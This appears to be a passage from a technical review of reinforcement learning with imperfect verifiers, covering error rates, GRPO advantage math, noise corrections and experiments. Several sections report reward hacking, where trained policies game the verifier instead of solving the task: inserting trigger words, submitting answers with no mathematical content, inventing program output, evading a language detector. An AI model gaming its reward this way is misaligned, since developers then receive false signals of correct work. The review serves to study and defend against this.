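Suppose the third verifier's scores are 1, 0.9 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Then $\lambda$ is about 0.17, and the multipliers are 8.3, 7.3 and 0, so a score of 1 has little advantage over 0.9. The method returns a top-scored response only 8% of the time, and its accuracy is 66%, compared with 10% for best-of-1,000. Drawing more samples changes neither of the method's figures. But with $\beta = 0.001$, the method would return only top-scored responses and do no better than best-of-1,000.

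Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using four reward models and up to 8,192 samples per problem. With the smallest reward model, best-of-N lowered the language model Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, relative to its own accuracy, and the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-N and 12.4% for the pessimistic method. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because they chose the best $\beta$ but left $N$ fixed. They attribute the small gap to the use of correct-or-incorrect rewards, for which theory predicts that best-of-N does well.

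### From selection to training

The precision ceiling also applies to the optimal policy under a KL penalty, because that policy keeps accepted responses in their original proportions. Dorner and colleagues show that as the penalty shrinks to zero, this policy approaches resampling until acceptance, so its accuracy in the opening example approaches 66.7%. The ceiling also applies to the training data when developers fine-tune a model on its own accepted responses. In the opening example, a third of those responses would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that such errors limit how much weaker models can gain from this kind of training.

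An actual training run can end above or below the ceiling. Without a penalty, the policy need not keep accepted responses in their original proportions. Training also changes parameters that all problems share, so what the policy learns on one problem can make correct responses more common on another. Resampling treats each problem separately, so it cannot improve this way.

Best-of-N can make an error at most N times as likely as it is under the base policy. If the base policy makes some error once in a billion responses, best-of-400 makes it at most 400 times in a billion. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. If the policy ever samples a rare error that the verifier rewards, that error can become common over many updates.

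The verifier's ROC curve changes with the policy. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, trained a policy on GSM8K with DPO, where success required both a correct answer and the right format. The policy's success rate on a single response rose from 30% to 65%. But the response their selector chose from 16 succeeded only 67% of the time, down from 73% before training, although the 16 more often included a successful response. The verifier's format check had helped selection because many of the base policy's failures were format failures. After training, the check still detected these almost perfectly, but the policy hardly ever produced them, and the check could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

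## Reinforcement learning when verifier errors are random

The simplest theory of training with an imperfect verifier assumes that the verifier's errors are *random*, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct. The false positive rate (FPR) is then the same for every incorrect response, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the same for every correct one.

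Real checkers rarely make random errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. Such a checker may reject 12/36 every time, and a policy can learn to simplify its fractions. To study random errors, researchers usually check responses accurately and then flip some of the verdicts at random.

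The previous section's ceiling on accuracy assumed that a response accepted once is always accepted, so it does not apply if the verifier samples a new verdict each time it scores a response. In that section's opening example, an incorrect response then receives an average reward of 0.05 and a correct one 0.90, so training can raise accuracy above the ceiling of 66.7%.

### The gap between correct and incorrect responses

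On average, a correct response earns $1-\mathrm{FNR}$ and an incorrect one earns FPR, so the difference is Youden's index, $J$. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both, which leaves the difference unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, conclude that the average advantages differ by

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{incorrect}] = \frac{J}{\sigma},$$

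where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. If a share $w$ of the policy's responses to a problem is wrong, the verifier accepts a share $s = 1-\mathrm{FNR}-Jw$ of them, and $\sigma = \sqrt{s(1-s)}$. The result is exact only for large groups.

Suppose half the responses are wrong, the false positive rate is 10% and the false negative rate is 20%. Then $J$ is 0.7, the verifier accepts 45% of responses, and $\sigma$ is 0.497. The gap is 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier.

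The same error rates reduce the gap more on hard problems. If 99% of responses are wrong, a perfect verifier gives a gap of about 10, because correct responses are rare. With the errors, the gap is only 2.3, because most accepted responses are false positives.

### How the share of wrong responses changes

Rad and colleagues first simplify the policy to a single number $z$ that sets the probability of a wrong response, $w = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The policy gradient lowers $z$ at a rate proportional to $w(1-w)$ times the advantage gap. A small change in $z$ changes $w$ by $w(1-w)$ times as much, so the same factor enters twice:

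$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong responses falls towards zero. If $J$ is zero, correct and incorrect responses have the same average advantage, and the policy changes only through random variation in sampling. If $J$ is negative, the share of wrong responses rises towards one. Whatever the value of $J$, a problem that the policy never solves stays unsolved, because training has no correct response to reinforce.

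According to this equation, random errors with a positive $J$ affect how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues give the rule of thumb that training with $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. The slowdown also depends on $\sigma$. With the error rates in the example above, going from 90% wrong answers to 10% takes about 1.6 times as long as with a perfect verifier, slightly more than $1/J = 1.43$.

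False positives slow training more than false negatives when most responses are wrong, and less when most are right. This follows from the equation, because swapping the two error rates leaves $J$ the same and has the same effect on $\sigma$ as swapping $w$ and $1-w$.

A fuller version of the model has several correct approaches and several wrong ones. When $J$ is positive, the correct approach that starts out most common eventually takes nearly all the probability, even with a perfect verifier. The remaining wrong responses become more evenly spread.

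### Experiments on writing programs

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They treated the unit tests as the oracle and flipped their verdicts at random. Training ran for 1,410 steps on 10,239 problems, with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. That share was about 12.8% before training.

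| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The runs stopped while the policies trained on noisy rewards were still behind, so the experiment cannot confirm that they eventually reach the same result as training on clean rewards. Rad and colleagues take no position on the final accuracy.

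At $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The difference was only 1.4 points, or about eight problems, but it fits the equation because most responses were wrong. At the starting accuracy, the equation gives a gap of 0.68 with false positives and 1.56 with false negatives. For groups of eight, the gaps are closer, about 0.60 and 0.75, because a verifier that rejects 70% of correct responses often rejects the whole group.

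Rad and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the end of training, but it contradicts their own findings. The share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$ if there are false negatives and $1/t^2$ if there are none, which would make false negatives more harmful than false positives. They found the opposite. The result also applies only when nearly all responses are correct, and these policies never came close to that.

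The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was much faster than the equation suggests. Rad and colleagues suggest that the limit on response length partly explains this. The training software gave zero reward to responses that exceeded the limit, so if the policy's responses grew longer as it got worse, this would have added false negatives and lowered $J$ further.

### Why other trials disagree

In other experiments, the loss of accuracy ranged from almost none to half. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated a lot of noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, training raised the model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 4.8% to 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, and to 75.9% when none were. With 50% flipped, the model learned nothing, as expected when $J$ is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$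 is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) flipped individual verdicts and found that accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. Llama-3.2-1B lost the most, falling from 65.7% to 35.0% on GSM8K with a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 50%. The choice of model mattered as much as the noise. With those rates at 30% and 40% on MATH, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points, while Qwen3-4B lost 27.4.

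El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, under a fixed KL penalty, random verifier errors lower the accuracy at which the policy settles. The errors reduce the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect responses from 1 to $J$. The optimal policy's odds of a correct response are therefore the reference policy's odds multiplied by $e^{J/\beta}$ instead of $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's coefficient.

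For $\beta = 0.04$ and $J = 0.1$, this factor is only about 12. If the base policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the optimal policy solves it only 58% of the time, however long training runs. This calculation omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation $\sigma$. Most of El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments also omit it, because they use Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the group mean from the reward.

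**A fixed training budget** makes slower learning show up as lower measured accuracy even without a penalty, as in Rad and colleagues' table. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested whether more computation closes this accuracy gap, using GSM8K and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The gap persisted when the researchers greatly increased the number of responses per problem. However, sampling more responses mainly makes each update less erratic and does little to increase the average advantage gap, so the experiment did not test the effect of training for longer.

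Another weakness of El Mansouri and colleagues' setup was that it omitted *ratio clipping*, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy's probabilities. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy with noisy rewards by about six points.

**The model's existing knowledge** can make the quality of the reward look unimportant. Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen2.5-7B just for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers, and its accuracy still exceeded 70%. Most of the rise from 5% to 72% therefore did not require correct verdicts, so the small loss from flipping 40% of verdicts is weak evidence of how such errors affect tasks where the model has to learn something new.

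In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the same 500 problems, although $J$ was zero. Correct rewards improved it by 29.1 points. Llama models gained little or got worse. The cause of Qwen's gains is still an open question. The model may have already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers attribute the gains to the strength of the model, or to clipping, which may reinforce habits the model already has.

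Flipping whole groups does less harm than flipping individual verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that when Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye flipped up to 15% of groups in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), performance fell by less than two points, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Groups in which every response is wrong may explain part of the difference. Such a group has no effect on training if its verdicts are all correct or all flipped, because the rewards are equal. But if each of eight verdicts independently has a 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong response is accepted. If exactly one is accepted, it gets an advantage of 2.65. These errors can cancel out over many groups, but they make training more erratic.

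### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both error rates can adjust each verdict $\tilde r$ in the same way as the scores of a verifier trained on flipped labels. This *backward correction* gives the reward

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}.$$

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct response then earns $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$ on average, and an incorrect one earns 0. The two possible rewards differ by $1/J$, where $J$ is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so they become very noisy when $J$ is small.

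This correction makes the rewards right on average, but it does not identify which verdicts are wrong. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes the shift by FPR, so if all problems share the same error rates, the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. Multiplying the learning rate by $1/J$ and lowering the KL coefficient from $\beta$ to $J\beta$ would have the same effect. Either approach restores the optimum for clean rewards.

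In ordinary GRPO, the correction cancels out, because dividing by the standard deviation removes any rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without verifier errors.

El Mansouri and colleagues' correction recovered at least part of the accuracy lost to artificial noise. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, with noise rates of 30% and 40%, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 68.3%, compared with 74.3% for clean rewards. With rates of 10% and 20%, Llama-3.2-1B rose from 59.8% to 71.0%, above its clean result of 65.7%. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. The original penalty may instead have been too strong or the learning rate too low, since the correction changes both.

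They also used two real reward models, after estimating their error rates from about 750 correct and 750 incorrect examples. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points with Dr. GRPO. Such estimates require more examples when $J$ is small. By their formula, estimating $J$ to within 10% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 88,000 examples of each kind if $J$ is 0.1.

The estimated rates did not predict which reward model would train the better policy. AceMath-7B-RM had the higher $J$ (0.59, compared with 0.46 for the other model), but without the correction, it produced the worse policy in both comparisons with Dr. GRPO. Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% accuracy with AceMath and 64.0% with the other model. One reason may be that the incorrect examples were correct answers with altered numbers, which may be unlike the policy's own mistakes. The reward models' errors may also not have been random.

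Some of the reported gains may be due to chance. One comparison applied the backward correction in ordinary GRPO without adjusting the standard deviation. This change should have had no effect, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model, more than the full correction gained in the same setting.

Cai and colleagues study both the backward correction and a *forward correction*, which needs only the false negative rate (FNR). The forward correction weights the updates so that their average direction is right. For example, accepted responses can get a weight of FNR and rejected ones $-(1-\mathrm{FNR})$. If the FNR is 20%, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct response then has an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. An incorrect response has an average weight of $-J$, so training makes it less likely whenever $J$ is positive. The false positive rate affects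 the size of the average update but not its direction.

According to Gupta and Joshi, a developer can estimate the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small verifier. When the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, the forward correction raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the corrections improved on the rule-based reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

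### Labels that match the model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key consistently affects every response to a problem. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied keys made from a model's own wrong answers. An earlier study had reported good results from training on answers that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked those answers with GPT-5 Pro and other tools and removed 16.4% of the examples, mostly because the answers were right, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

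Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on the 500 MATH problems when trained on these problems than when trained on correct answer keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Even when only 10% of the keys were wrong, the average score over several benchmarks fell by 1.5 points.

During training, the average reward was about two and a half times as high with the wrong keys as with the right ones. The wrong keys contained answers the model already tended to give, so it could easily match them. Training then made those wrong answers more likely. Given several attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model.

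*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong label can influence training only if the policy can produce a response that matches it. A random number used as the label should therefore do less harm than one of the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang found the opposite: when they used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model's. Rare matches may explain this, because a single accepted response in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.9, even if it matched by chance.

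Corrections based on overall error rates fail here because $J$ differs from problem to problem. Suppose the policy gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time and other wrong answers 20% of the time. If the key contains the common wrong answer, the checker rejects every correct response (a false negative rate of 100%) and accepts five sevenths of the incorrect ones (a false positive rate of 71%), so $J$ is −0.71 on that problem.

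If half the problems have such a key and the other half have the right one, the overall rates are 50% and 36%, and $J$ appears to be 0.14. A backward correction with these rates would multiply every advantage by about seven, including those that reinforce the wrong answer. The correction would need to reverse the sign of the advantages only on problems with wrong keys, but a developer who knew which problems those were could remove or repair them instead.

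Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half the keys wrong and gave it the true noise rates. Neither it nor four other GRPO variants consistently improved on ordinary GRPO, and all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys.

The same problem occurs with human mistakes. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found that 372 needed correcting. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the originals. The forward correction did not reliably close this gap either.

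Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, point out that making an update smaller cannot fix its direction. Their method therefore checks each update before using it, accepting those with strong verifier signals, sending uncertain ones to a second verifier and discarding the rest. With a 0.8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, it used 41% of the proposed updates, and about 7% of those had the wrong direction, compared with nearly 10% if the same number had been selected at random. The second verifier helps only if it does not share the first one's mistakes. If both used the same wrong answer key, for example, they would make the same errors.

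## Errors that a policy learns to trigger

If a verifier consistently accepts wrong responses that have a certain feature, a policy can learn to produce that feature to raise its reward. It cannot exploit random errors this way, because they don't favour any particular kind of wrong response. Gupta and Joshi call a consistent false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it. An error can therefore be exploitable by one policy but harmless with another that never produces the feature.

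### Why learned verifiers have such errors

A learned verifier learns whatever features correlated with correctness in its training data. Suppose that 30% of the base policy's responses number their steps, and that 90% of these are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. A verifier that can detect the numbering but cannot check the mathematics minimises its squared loss by scoring numbered responses 0.9 and the rest 0.4. Its average score is 0.55, which matches the share of responses that are correct. If the policy then learns to number the steps of every response but reasons no better, the average score rises to 0.9 while the share of correct responses stays at 55%.

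This verifier's error appears when the policy changes. The verifier is perfectly calibrated on the base policy's responses, so labelling more of them would only confirm its scores.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general explanation. A score compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score, and the fabricated one may be easier to produce. Strong optimisation also moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the verifier's training data, and surface features can largely determine the scores of these responses.

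### How training amplifies a rare feature

Suppose the verifier always accepts responses with a certain feature, which make up a share $f$ of the policy's responses to a problem. It accepts a share $a$ of the others. In GRPO, a response with the feature has an average advantage of $(1-a)/\sigma$ over one without it, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a single parameter controls how often the feature appears, the reasoning behind Rad and colleagues' equation for random errors gives

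$$\frac{df}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{1-a}{\sigma}\,f^2(1-f)^2.$$

The feature's spread therefore depends on its initial frequency and its advantage over other responses. While $f$ is small, growth is proportional to $f^2$. If the advantage stayed constant, a feature that started at 0.1% would take about 40 times as long to reach half of all responses as one that started at 5%.

The advantage shrinks as the policy learns to solve the problem. For a feature in 5% of responses, the advantage is 1.87 when the verifier accepts 20% of the other responses, but only 0.34 when it accepts 90%. A rare feature may therefore stay rare because correct responses become common first, although it has more time to spread on hard problems.

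The policy also has to produce the feature in the first place. With 256 responses per step, the odd format from the earlier example, which occurs in 0.1% of responses, would appear about once every four steps. A feature that occurs once in a million responses would have only a 12% chance of appearing at all in 500 steps.

The equation describes how the feature spreads but not whether accepted errors displace correct responses. Moya and colleagues derive a condition for this, assuming exact gradients and a verifier that accepts every correct response. Let $h$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let $g_G$, $g_H$ and $g_N$ be the gradients of the log-probability that the policy produces a correct response, an accepted error and a rejected response. The share $h$ grows exactly when

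$$(g_H - g_G)\cdot(g_G - g_N) + h\,\|g_H - g_G\|^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if the parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $h$ if the gradients stay the same, so an increase in accepted errors can lead to further increases.

In the simplest case, each of the three groups has its own parameter, and the two terms are −1 and $2h$. Accepted errors then gain on correct responses only if they already make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. In a real network the groups share parameters, so errors can gain even when they make up a smaller share. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness declined from the outset when $h$ started at 50%. When $h$ started at 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 10% it kept improving for as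 long as they recorded it.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested how consistent errors affect a policy by adding known faults to an exact verifier. The policy had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, using 64 new problems per step and four responses to each problem. The table gives *pass@1*, the share of single attempts that were correct, on 500 other problems.

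| Fault in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong responses | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct responses | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct responses that use a common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
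| Accepts any response that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Before training* | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three outcomes. In a *delay*, the oracle reward lags behind that of clean training but eventually reaches a similar level. In a *plateau*, it rises but settles at a lower level. In a *collapse*, it eventually falls. Random errors and consistent false negatives mostly caused delays, although OLMo's final reward was well below that of clean training when the verifier rejected half its correct responses.

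Consistent false positives caused the plateaus and collapses. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then received the same reward, so the policy had little left to learn from.

The two trigger words had very different effects because each was associated with a different way of answering. The policy put the polite word at the start of its answer and then mostly solved the sum correctly. When the trigger was the name of a programming language, the policy wrote code that it could not run and invented the output.

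The policies learned less than the plateaus suggest. Lowering the sampling temperature raises the untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%, not far below the 64.3% it reached after training with the polite word as the trigger.

Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* to measure how strongly it is associated with correct answers. They compute each response's GRPO advantage from the oracle's verdicts, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger. They then train OLMo separately with each of 51 three-word phrases as the trigger, and report four examples in detail.

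| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Less common phrases with a positive conditional advantage also spread, because the policy learned them along with correct solutions. Less common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out and did little harm. Every phrase initially appeared in 5% to 15% of responses, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with much rarer triggers.

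Gupta and Joshi say that in these results the loss of accuracy follows the product of frequency and conditional advantage, but that product does not rank the four examples in order of harm. When the verifier accepted the programming-language trigger only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage depends on the oracle's verdicts, so it does not change with how often the verifier makes the error. The simpler explanation is that responses with the trigger receive an average reward of about 0.5, so they are at a disadvantage once the policy solves more than half the problems.

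The initial error rate predicted the quality of the final policies poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by accepting only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the final policies worse, possibly because it taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false negative rate started near 100%, but this only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to evade the program that detected the language.

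A model's existing behaviour also mattered. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never named the programming language, so that error did not affect it. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo model had the same three outcomes as the smaller one.

Egashira and colleagues then replaced the faulty verifier with the oracle at regular intervals. When they used the oracle once every ten steps, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. In the case that had collapsed, this slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it required the oracle at every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and gave no learning signal, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the oracle.

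### Exploitation of learned models

Researchers had already studied this problem in preference-based reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) measured how scores from a learned reward model, and from another learned model standing in for the oracle, changed under optimisation. According to a summary by Moya and colleagues, the loss of intended reward grew with stronger optimisation. Researchers later combined several reward models, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

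Learned verifiers bring back a problem that checking answers against a key seemed to avoid. Gupta and Joshi cite a paper that called exact matching unhackable. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with several verifiers. A rule checked each answer first, and a language model judged only those that the rule rejected. At each checkpoint, they compared the reward with GPT-4o's judgements on responses to 1,000 training problems.

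They fine-tuned one 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On the answers that the rule had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. During reinforcement learning, however, the reward it gave jumped at around step 450 while the oracle reward did not. The oracle reward later fell steeply and training collapsed. The policy had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the verifier accepted.

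Even the best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rule alone and 57.3% with the same verifier before fine-tuning. On general science questions, the rewards separated after about 200 steps. The best policy then scored 35.9%, compared with 36.4% for the untrained model and 41.4% after training with the rule alone.

The reward from a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a response more ways to influence the verdict, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a verifier to ignore irrelevant text. The evidence for this is limited because they trained a policy against only one discriminative verifier. Another fine-tuned verifier that writes out its reasoning also worked well, and policies trained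 against it reached 57.0% on the mathematics benchmarks and 45.0% on science.

Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers on deliberately misleading answers. The discriminative verifier accepted at most about 1% of them in any main category. The successful reasoning verifier and the one without fine-tuning each accepted more than a quarter in at least one category, but the policies trained against these two verifiers did not exploit them. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy trained against the verifier without fine-tuning was too weak to find that verifier's errors.

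Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The verifier marks each item on a list of criteria as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted score. Both verifiers were general language models instructed to judge, and their marks were checked against those of a panel of three stronger models. Before training, the weak verifier wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, while the strong one wrongly credited about 5% in each.

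Every 25 steps, a three-member panel reviewed the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the last check. With the weak verifier, the share that all three members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak medical verifier in the same way.

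The measure counts only new credits, so part of the rise could reflect there being fewer real improvements left to make. But the policy trained with the weak verifier also got worse on an external medical benchmark, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. The proportions of each type of mistake barely changed throughout, so training mainly produced more mistakes of the same types.

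A strong verifier can still apply a poor list of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with a stronger verifier, judges using the list preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the base model. That disagreement comes from what the list leaves out, so a more accurate verifier would not fix it.

### Predicting exploitation before training

Judges like GPT-4o can share errors with the verifier they check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action by citing the relevant features out of ten. There are 124,416 possible combinations of features, and the program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The true reward is high when the model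 cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

One imperfect verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalise citing extra ones. After 150 training steps, its score had reached 0.940, but the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. Late in the run that exploited the verifier, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered.

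Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. Policies learned to exploit verifiers that overrated explanations and often misranked them. A language model used as a judge misranked only 9% of pairs, and training against it gave a true reward of 0.865, about the same as training against the exact reward. The researchers had informally expected this judge to be exploited because it scored the initial policy too high.

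Another verifier checked only whether the decision was right, so it was no better than chance at comparing explanations. The policy did not exploit this weakness, because nearly every response soon received the full reward and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. Predicting this outcome requires a short trial run as well as tests of the verifier.

The size of the loss in true reward was much harder to predict. In ten further runs with different software and settings, the verifier that ignored extra features always led to a lower true reward than exact training, and in seven of them the loss exceeded two standard errors. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for this gap, but none accounted for it.

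### What verifier feedback cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, a developer cannot detect exploitation from the training record alone, for example by looking for a sudden rise in reward. The verifier could give the same verdicts whether all the responses it accepts are correct or some are wrong. Training would then produce the same responses, rewards and gradients with the same probabilities in both cases, so a monitor that uses only this record would raise an alarm equally often in each.

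The same argument shows that no monitor can guarantee the right label for an accepted response, even with the information that some accepted responses are wrong. Likewise, no change to training that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct responses. This includes a KL penalty, which depends only on the policies. These results assume that nothing else is known about correctness. A person who notices that the responses no longer contain mathematics has outside knowledge, as does a developer who audits a sample.

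Moya and colleagues use such audits to correct the policy's updates. They find the update direction that makes the audited errors less likely, then remove the part of it that would change how fast total acceptance grows. If the verifier accepts every correct response, any probability this correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses. The guarantee holds only if the audits represent the policy's accepted errors and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for them.

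The method was tested on Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mixture of examples, 30% of which were wrong answers that the verifier would accept. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the policy's responses, while 2.2% of all responses were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The task made the error unusually easy to learn, so these figures do not indicate how often such a collapse would happen elsewhere.

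### False positives that did not grow

Ordinary unit tests also make consistent errors, since a program that wrongly passes will pass every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the effect of these errors in an experiment with preregistered main analyses. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark, with rewards from either the original tests (about three per task) or a separate set (about 105 per task). Each condition used five random seeds and 400 training steps.

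The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the larger test sets, but policies trained with the larger sets solved only 0.20 points more of the new tasks, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Only about half of these programs were actually wrong, and most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or their inputs.

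Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. Untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output, and on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Where correct and wrong programs both passed, they received equal rewards, so the wrong ones had no advantage over the correct ones. But in about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra ones, so only false positives received positive advantages.

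An 800-step follow-up with two other models also found no growth in false positives. The evidence is strong for only one of them, because the test on the other would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. In the main experiment, training improved performance on new tasks by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 points, which the result cannot rule out, would be over a third of that improvement. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might also find errors that these small models did not.

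### Does reproducibility matter more than the error rate?

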